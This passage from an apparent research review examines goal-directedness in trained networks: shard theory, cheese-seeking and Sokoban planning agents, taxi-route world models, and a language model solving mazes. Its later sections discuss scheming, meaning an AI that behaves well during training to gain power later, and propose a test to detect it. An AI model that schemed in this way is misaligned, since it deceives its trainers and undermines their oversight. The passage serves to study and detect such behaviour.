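The network fits shard theory's account of context, because it had learned two goals whose influence on its behavior depended on the situation. It provides little evidence about mature shards, since nobody showed that it had a world model or compared plans. Many other theories also allow a network to learn two goals that training never separated.

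### What researchers have found since

The maze network was small even by 2023 standards, and it now matters mostly for the work that followed. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* credits it with leading to the discovery that researchers can steer language models in a similar way, by adding to their internal activity.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tested the same network in mazes without walls. The cheese changed the mouse's direction only when it was fairly near. Along the maze's diagonal, the cheese's effect on the network's activity had mostly faded about four squares away. But the presence of cheese at any distance was detectable from almost any layer with a simple statistical test. The network therefore represents distant cheese without acting on it, as one would expect of a shard that needs the right context. The pull toward the top-right corner also depended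 on where the mouse was. With no cheese, the mouse headed there from near the other edges and corners, but showed no clear direction in the middle.

The study of multiple goals used a smaller network and a game in which the player must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets at different levels of activity, whereas the cheese had seemed to have its own channels. In a maze with no locks, the network still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added the same amount to every number in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time.

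Shards are harder to find if several goals share the same channels, because researchers can't identify a shard by pointing to a part of the network. The result comes from one game and mostly from one stage of training, and the added amounts pushed the network outside its normal range of activity. The blue-key preference doesn't depend on this interference, and it resembles the ants' habit of taking a detour after the obstacle has gone.

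| Test | A person, according to shard theory | The maze and key networks |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Pass if the shard is active and the world model is accurate | The mouse went for nearby cheese and otherwise mostly towards the top right |
| New obstacle | Pass by planning | Pass in many newly generated mazes |
| Dead end | Pass if the planner finds the way out | The mouse often reached the cheese in mazes where every wrong turn is a dead end |
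| Changed goal or route | Quick to change route, possibly slow to give up the goal | The mouse often ignored cheese that was far from its usual place; the key network kept its order without locks |

### Genes and innate drives

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory leaves too little to the genes. He cited a 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability of human traits was 49%. Heritability is the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and noted that the family a child grows up in usually makes little difference.

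Pope replied that he would have guessed about 50% himself. According to shard theory, genes can't easily hardwire a fear of death, because each brain learns the concept of death and stores it in a different place. But genes can make one baby's reward circuits respond more strongly to smiles than another's, and the two children may grow up with different values as a result. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes similarly accepts both that genes strongly influence personality and that people learn their goals and preferences within their lifetimes.

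Byrnes uses disgust to show how innate reactions and learning fit together. The facial expression and the feeling are innate, but people learn most of what triggers them. The thought of licking one's own armpit can cause disgust, although no gene specifies that thought. Heritability figures can't be used to choose between this account and Miller's, because they measure how much genes matter but not how genes act.

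Useful behavior that appears before any reward is harder for shard theory to explain. Hormonal changes during pregnancy prepare a mother to groom and care for her first young as soon as they are born. Rats starved of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. Defenders of shard theory have conceded that innate circuits explain these cases better than a version of the theory based only on reward and prediction.

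### The role of the brain's structure

In some versions of shard theory, values depend mainly on experience and relatively little on how the learning system is built. Rishika Bose, who compared the theory with research on human learning, doubts this. A dog's brain has most of the same parts as a person's, but a dog raised like a child would not end up with a child's values. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of brain structure because dogs also have different bodies and probably different innate rewards.

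Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, points to small networks that learned the same arithmetic task. One type solved it with three to five wave patterns, while another type of about the same size used up to 50. This shows that a network's structure can affect what it learns, though the example concerns methods of arithmetic rather than values.

Bose also objects that people learn by copying others and from what they are told, not only from reward, and that a conscious plan can override a conditioned urge. Pope and Turner acknowledge that they left out imitation and culture. Their theory allows for conscious plans, since shards act through a planner, but it doesn't predict when a plan to diet will override the urge to eat a doughnut.

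### What the theory rules out

Pope and Turner argue that shard theory could be proved wrong because it rules out some behaviour. Their invented example is that people become timid near tall sunflowers. The theory implies that this is false, because nothing in most people's past would have rewarded it. But for behaviour that does exist, it's usually easy to think of a past reward that might have caused it. Pope and Turner explain people's obedience in Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an authority figure told participants to give electric shocks, by earlier rewards for obeying parents and teachers, but they couldn't have predicted how many people would obey.

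The devaluation test shows the same weakness. Suppose a child gets ill from juice and has no chance to seek it again before the test. Her juice shard may still be strong, so she might go for the juice. Or her world model may predict illness, and another shard may outbid the juice shard. Shard theory allows either result unless someone can measure the shards beforehand, and Chan notes that the theory neither defines a shard precisely nor gives a procedure for finding one.

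Researchers could get firmer predictions by training many networks with the reward in one context, varying the context step by step, and stating in advance how fast the pull should weaken. The cheese experiments came close, but they measured the weakening in networks that already existed.

### Do shards merge into one planner?

Even if values begin as shards, they may not remain separate. Thane Ruthenis argues that a mind capable of general problem-solving will eventually use that ability to examine its own shards. For example, someone camping in a forest hears crunching noises at night and becomes alert without knowing why. On reflection, she works out the rule behind her reaction, and then the goal behind the rule, which is to avoid being ambushed. She can then pursue that goal in ways the shard could not, such as by not camping beside a waterfall that would drown out such noises.

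In Ruthenis's account, the process then repeats. Avoiding ambushes, escaping from unwinnable fights and living where there is food all point to a broader goal, such as staying alive. That goal and others point to a still broader one, until a single goal governs the planner. Ruthenis expects training to push advanced minds towards this outcome, because a planner with one goal can work out new heuristics in an unfamiliar environment, where old ones may fail. He doesn't think that shards favour this outcome.

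Turner accepts that shards can come to control a general planner, but he sees no reason they would then lose control of it. He thinks shards also drive reflection on one's values. A shard for caring about people would bid against any conclusion that led to people dying, however neatly that conclusion summed up the other values. He also doubts that consistent choices require one overriding goal. A person can trade ice cream against diamonds at a steady rate without devoting her life to either.

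A few shards could also become dominant without merging. A shard that plans ahead can steer a person away from contexts that activate its rivals, as the health shard does in the shop, and the rivals then receive no further reward. Chan illustrates this with a rule in which a shard of strength *s* determines the choice with probability proportional to exp(*s*). Two equally strong shards each determine it half the time, but if one gains 3 units of strength, the other does so only about 5% of the time. Bose replies that people's need to diet shows that planning shards don't reliably win.

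Adults who have reflected on their lives for decades still avoid the sweets aisle, which is evidence against quick or complete merging in people. It is weaker evidence about minds that could inspect their own heuristics more thoroughly than people can. To test Ruthenis's prediction, researchers could train a series of increasingly capable networks in varied surroundings and measure how much each one's goal depends on context, as the cheese-seeking network's goal depended on its distance from the cheese. If he is right, that dependence should shrink as the networks get better at solving unfamiliar problems.

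## Neural networks trained without built-in planning

The network that steered a mouse to cheese had no built-in planner, and nobody showed whether it had learned to plan. Some game-playing programs do have one, such as MuZero, which tries out sequences of moves in a model of the game before making a move. A model-free network, which learns from reward alone, has no built-in planner, so one might expect it to rely on heuristics.

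To find out whether such a network plans, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate program, to predict something such as the agent's next move from the numbers inside the network. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the best evidence comes from changing those numbers and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### A foraging agent studied like an animal

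*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) used methods from animal research to study a model-free agent. The agent moved around a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares but saw only the 9-by-11 block around it. It earned reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. It ate cows, which ran out temporarily in places where it had eaten them, and predators chased it when they saw it. Every episode had a new layout.

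In a new arena, the trained agent first explored in widening loops around its starting point, much like an ant on a search walk. Later it went straight back to places where it had found food. It tended to return to places where it had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often than in the places it passed over.

The network carried some of its activity over from one step to the next, which gave it a memory. A probe could use this activity to estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, better than a simple baseline could. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like. The result is good evidence of memory but weak evidence of lookahead, because an agent's future position is also predictable if it simply keeps heading for one remembered place, as an ant does. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the activity would change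 the agent's path.

During training, the agent had to estimate its own position as well as earn reward. Without this extra task, the agent did worse in large arenas, and the probe did no better than the baseline, so reward alone had not led the network to keep a usable record of where the agent was.

### Sokoban agents that learned to plan

The evidence for lookahead is much stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets among walls. The player can't pull a box, so one pushed into a corner is stuck there, and an early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a model-free network that plays the game well. It processes the board several times before each move, and it solves more puzzles when given extra processing time before its first move.

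In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network trained without built-in planning as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

To look for plans inside the network, the researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was still computing its plan.

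The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists of examples. In one, the network first marked a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer route because the direct one was impossible.

The researchers tested the last condition by editing the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by either kind of route. The agent normally took the short route. They then added numbers to the network's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent or the box towards the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81%. Random edits of similar size had the same effect in at most about a third of levels.

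Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its routes:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these pieces a little with each round of processing, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It favours straight lines and turns mainly where it can't go straight on.
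3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along any path that runs into them and erase it, which lets another path take its place.
4. If two directions remain possible at the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

Every step is a local rule that makes the value at one square depend on the squares around it. Together the rules compare routes before the agent moves, which is lookahead. The process is similar to the spreading activation that Mataric designed for the robot Toto, but the network's version came from training.

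The network also favours short routes in an unusual way. It completes the shorter of two routes first, and that route then suppresses the other. The values along a path don't include the small penalty that each move carried in training. If each end of a path grows by one square per round, a route of 6 squares joins up after three rounds and a route of 10 squares after five. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

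The researchers also erased the stored values in the 59 channels that hold the paths, and the share of puzzles the network solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. They found the same main parts in four other networks they trained separately.

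A network without a built-in planner can therefore learn to plan. Sokoban makes this relatively easy, because the agent sees the whole board and the network's internal grid has the same layout. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

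### Taxi routes and forced detours

Other networks did well but did not learn to cope with disturbances. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next turn of a taxi route through Manhattan from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The networks never saw a map. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

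The researchers then sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of rides that still followed a valid route to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes had no training in recovering from a wrong turn, because those routes contain none. Training on random walks, which contain many, produced a network that recovered far better. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map from that network's rides, the map had streets running in impossible directions. They concluded that the network had not learned the real map.

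In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the random-walk network did have a good map. They could tell from its internal activity which intersection the taxi was at, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position more than half the time.

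The network failed because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the current position weakened, and the pattern for another intersection could replace it. The next turn was often still legal, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. At other times, the network produced a turn that didn't exist at the taxi's location. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate under the hardest detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

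They also found that the network, though trained only to predict the next turn, had acquired what they call a goal compass, activity that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. This is the direction of *g* − *x*, the vector that takes a desert ant home. When the researchers fixed the compass at north, the taxi headed north. When they removed it, the network still produced legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

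The map limits the network to legal turns, and the compass favours those that lead towards the goal. Neither mechanism compares routes, so a network can have a map without using it for lookahead. The networks trained on shortest routes also had a compass, but the researchers could identify only 13 to 17% of intersections to the same standard. This fits the networks' failure after detours, but it doesn't explain how one of them found the shortest route so reliably, since a compass alone would often miss it.

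Beckmann and colleagues tested two later, narrower networks that did better, each succeeding on about 78% of rides under the hardest detours. Their maps were about as good as the large network's, but the narrower networks confused intersections less often. One of them used the method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which also trains a network to predict its own next internal state.

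### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that reasons in text before it answers. The model received a maze as text, with the walls, its position and the goal visible, and chose one move at a time. It chose the best possible move 97% of the time in 7-by-7 mazes and 79% of the time in 15-by-15 mazes. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but chose the best move 67% of the time in the mazes with the densest walls.

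The researchers then rotated or mirrored the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a measurable difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, a kind of problem Bug1 can't solve. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, and both are common in games, so the model may have already learned the sequence instead of working it out.

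When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17% of trips. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key that lay on one of them 67% of the time. It reached the goal on 71% of those trips, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The effect resembles a habit that survives devaluation, but a weak one, because the model still reached the goal on 99% of trips in the maze without a door.

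A probe reconstructed a rough map of the maze from the model's activity. It classified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if this map had been correct. Many mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these moves could fit the map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

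The evidence that the model uses this map is weaker than the evidence for the Sokoban and taxi networks. Editing the activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited all layers at once, so they regard the causal link as unproven.

### Lookahead written out in text

A model that reasons in text can write down two routes, count the steps and choose the shorter one. This is lookahead even if a heuristic produces each word, because the model compares the routes before it acts. The same model could choose a move out of habit and write very little, or write a justification that played no part in the choice. An observer who sees only the move can't tell these cases apart.

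Arghal and colleagues compared the model's activity before and after it wrote out its reasoning. A probe correctly predicted the next move 42% of the time before the writing and 66% afterwards, so at least part of the choice seems to happen during the writing. But the activity already contained some information about later moves before the writing began, when the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The map of the maze was harder to read from the activity after the writing, perhaps because the map was less useful once the move had been chosen.

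Language models can also meet non-spatial obstacles, such as a tool that stops working. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave models 830 questions and a library of 4,450 small programs for looking up the answers. Every question had at least two solutions that used different programs. When a model tried its first solution, the researchers could disable the program it called. All the models did worse when this happened and often failed to find the alternative, especially when they had many irrelevant programs to choose from. If no solution was left, some models recognised this, while others kept trying until they ran out of turns.

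Those models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old. The experiment is a useful way to test how models respond to new obstacles, but its results don't show how well current models recover.

| Test | Sokoban networks | Taxi networks | Language model in mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Pass in many unfamiliar levels | Mostly pass after training on random walks; fail after training on shortest routes | Pass; swapping start and goal made no measurable difference |
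| New obstacle | Formed new plans in some levels where walls appeared | Not tested; the researchers forced wrong turns but closed no streets | Often pass, with more mistakes among dense walls |
| Dead end | Can drop a blocked route before moving | Not tested in these studies | Fetched the key to a locked door every time |
| Changed goal or route | Usually took the longer route when researchers edited its plan | Changed direction when researchers turned the goal compass | Sometimes went for a key that had no use |

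### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that one part of the system holds the goal and another, made up of knowledge and reasoning, works out how to reach it. Changing the goal would then redirect the system without making it less capable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. In the messy kind, goal pursuit comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and skills.

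Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and places people somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task by reasoning, but may not want a biscuit until she walks past the jar. Carlsmith expects AI systems to end up with a similar mixture. Explicit reasoning is more useful in varied surroundings, because heuristics fail in new conditions, while heuristics suit a narrow range of tasks because they are fast. A bond trader with good rules of thumb can outperform one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules might fail in another market.

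The networks in this section fall at different points on this scale. The taxi network has something close to a separate place for its goal, since researchers could rotate the compass without impairing the network's ability to make legal turns. The language model's tendency to move toward keys is a less clear case, because both an association from training and the goal in the prompt influenced its moves.

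Carlsmith thinks messiness doesn't make a system safe, and he gives people as an example. People act largely on habit and impulse, yet they make long-term plans, seek power and do great harm. The example shows that a messy system can be dangerous, but not how likely any particular AI system is to become dangerous. People also have flexible reasoning, which many heuristic systems lack. Carlsmith thinks an AI that matches people on diverse tasks would need such reasoning too, so it would be able to plan despite being messy.

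Messiness does weaken some specific worries, such as scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it has calculated that this will help it gain power later. With clean goal-directedness, a small change to the goal could turn a helpful system into an equally competent schemer. In a messy system, training might have to change many heuristics at once to produce a schemer, which might also do its job worse. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, one who enjoys the work and one who loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities. The animal lover would probably work less efficiently, because compassion affects how a person handles animals as well as what that person wants.

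### Do larger models fail less coherently?

A more reassuring view is that systems built from heuristics will mostly fail at random, without steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) turns the idea into a measurement by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

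error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose two robots are meant to stop at a mark. One always stops 3 centimetres to the right. The other stops 3 centimetres to the right half the time and 3 centimetres to the left the rest of the time. Both have an average squared error of 9 square centimetres, which comes entirely from bias for the first robot and entirely from variance for the second.

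The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If errors were mostly bias, the model would seem to be consistently pursuing a wrong objective, whereas errors that were mostly variance would look more like industrial accidents. In a synthetic task, variance came to make up most of the error as models got larger.

If this also holds for powerful AI systems, it makes one kind of disaster less likely. But incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when both bias and variance shrink. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. A rise in incoherence therefore does not mean that bias has grown faster or that accidents have become more common.

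Random errors are also the kind that feedback corrects best, as the Bee-Nav drone's flights home showed. A system that acts repeatedly could therefore make scattered mistakes and still keep returning to a harmful goal. Feedback would not help if the goal changed at random at each step. To tell whether incoherence makes a system safer, researchers need to know whether its goal varies or only its steps towards the goal.

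### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

These comparisons assume that researchers can tell what a system's goal is, which Rajcic and Søgaard doubt. They criticise a 2024 measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues that scores how goal-directed a system is by how well a hypothesis about what it is optimising predicts its behaviour. If a mouse always moves towards cheese, the hypothesis that it is trying to reach the cheese predicts its moves well, so the mouse gets a high score.

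One difficulty is that the same moves fit many goals. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Another difficulty is that ability affects the score. If every path ends in the same place, random wandering looks like perfect pursuit. When two mice react to each other, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

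They argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the problem, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal pursuit. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that any measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, and that researchers should use realistic simulations to study how the behaviour arises.

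This argument holds for the taxi network. It learned to wander from training on random walks, so it often passes its destination and loops back before stopping. Most of its rides fit either of two goals, reaching the destination or producing a plausible random walk that ends there.

Their experiment with 1,000 networks is less persuasive. Many different sets of connection strengths can do the same job, so they are a poor place to look for a goal. Beckmann and colleagues instead looked at the network's activity during a ride. They found a compass in that activity and could steer the taxi by turning the compass. This lets researchers predict what the taxi will do next, though it doesn't reveal the one true description of the goal. Researchers can also reduce the problem of ability by first measuring what a system can do, or by judging its moves against its own internal map, as Arghal and colleagues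 did.

### A system that only answers questions

A homing ant has a goal signal, gets feedback on its progress and acts repeatedly. A system that gives a single answer and stops has only some of these features.

| Ingredient | Homing ant | A single answer | Answers in a loop with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal signal | The stored position of the nest | Possible | Possible, and the surrounding program can restate the goal each time |
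| Feedback | Its own steps and the views it passes | Only the text so far | The results of its actions |
| Repeated action | Step after step until it gets home | Word after word until the answer ends | One action after another until the task ends |

The taxi networks are simple question-answering systems that take a pair of places and return a list of turns. The random-walk network had a goal signal, and it usually still reached the destination when the researchers forced a wrong turn into its answer. A system can therefore pursue a goal within one answer, but the pursuit ends with the answer and is directed at how the text should continue. If a user ignores its advice, a system without memory or tools cannot detect this and does not try again.

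This safeguard depends on how people use the model. In the maze experiment, the language model only answered where to move next. A program around it carried out each move and sent back the new position, and this loop turned the answers into a path through the maze. A developer can add such a loop to a question-answering model without retraining it. A user can create the same loop by following the model's advice, reporting what happened and asking what to do next.

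A single answer does not rule out lookahead either. The Sokoban network compares routes before it makes one move, and a language model could compare the effects of different answers before it gives one. But Carlsmith thinks that a model trained to handle short requests could earn much of its reward through local heuristics, and that scheming would require extra calculation about the model's own future. Researchers could look for this calculation with a version of the devaluation test, keeping the question the same but changing what they tell the model about the answer's later effects, such as whether it will influence the model's own training. If the best answer to the user is the same in both cases, a model that only answers the question should give it both times.
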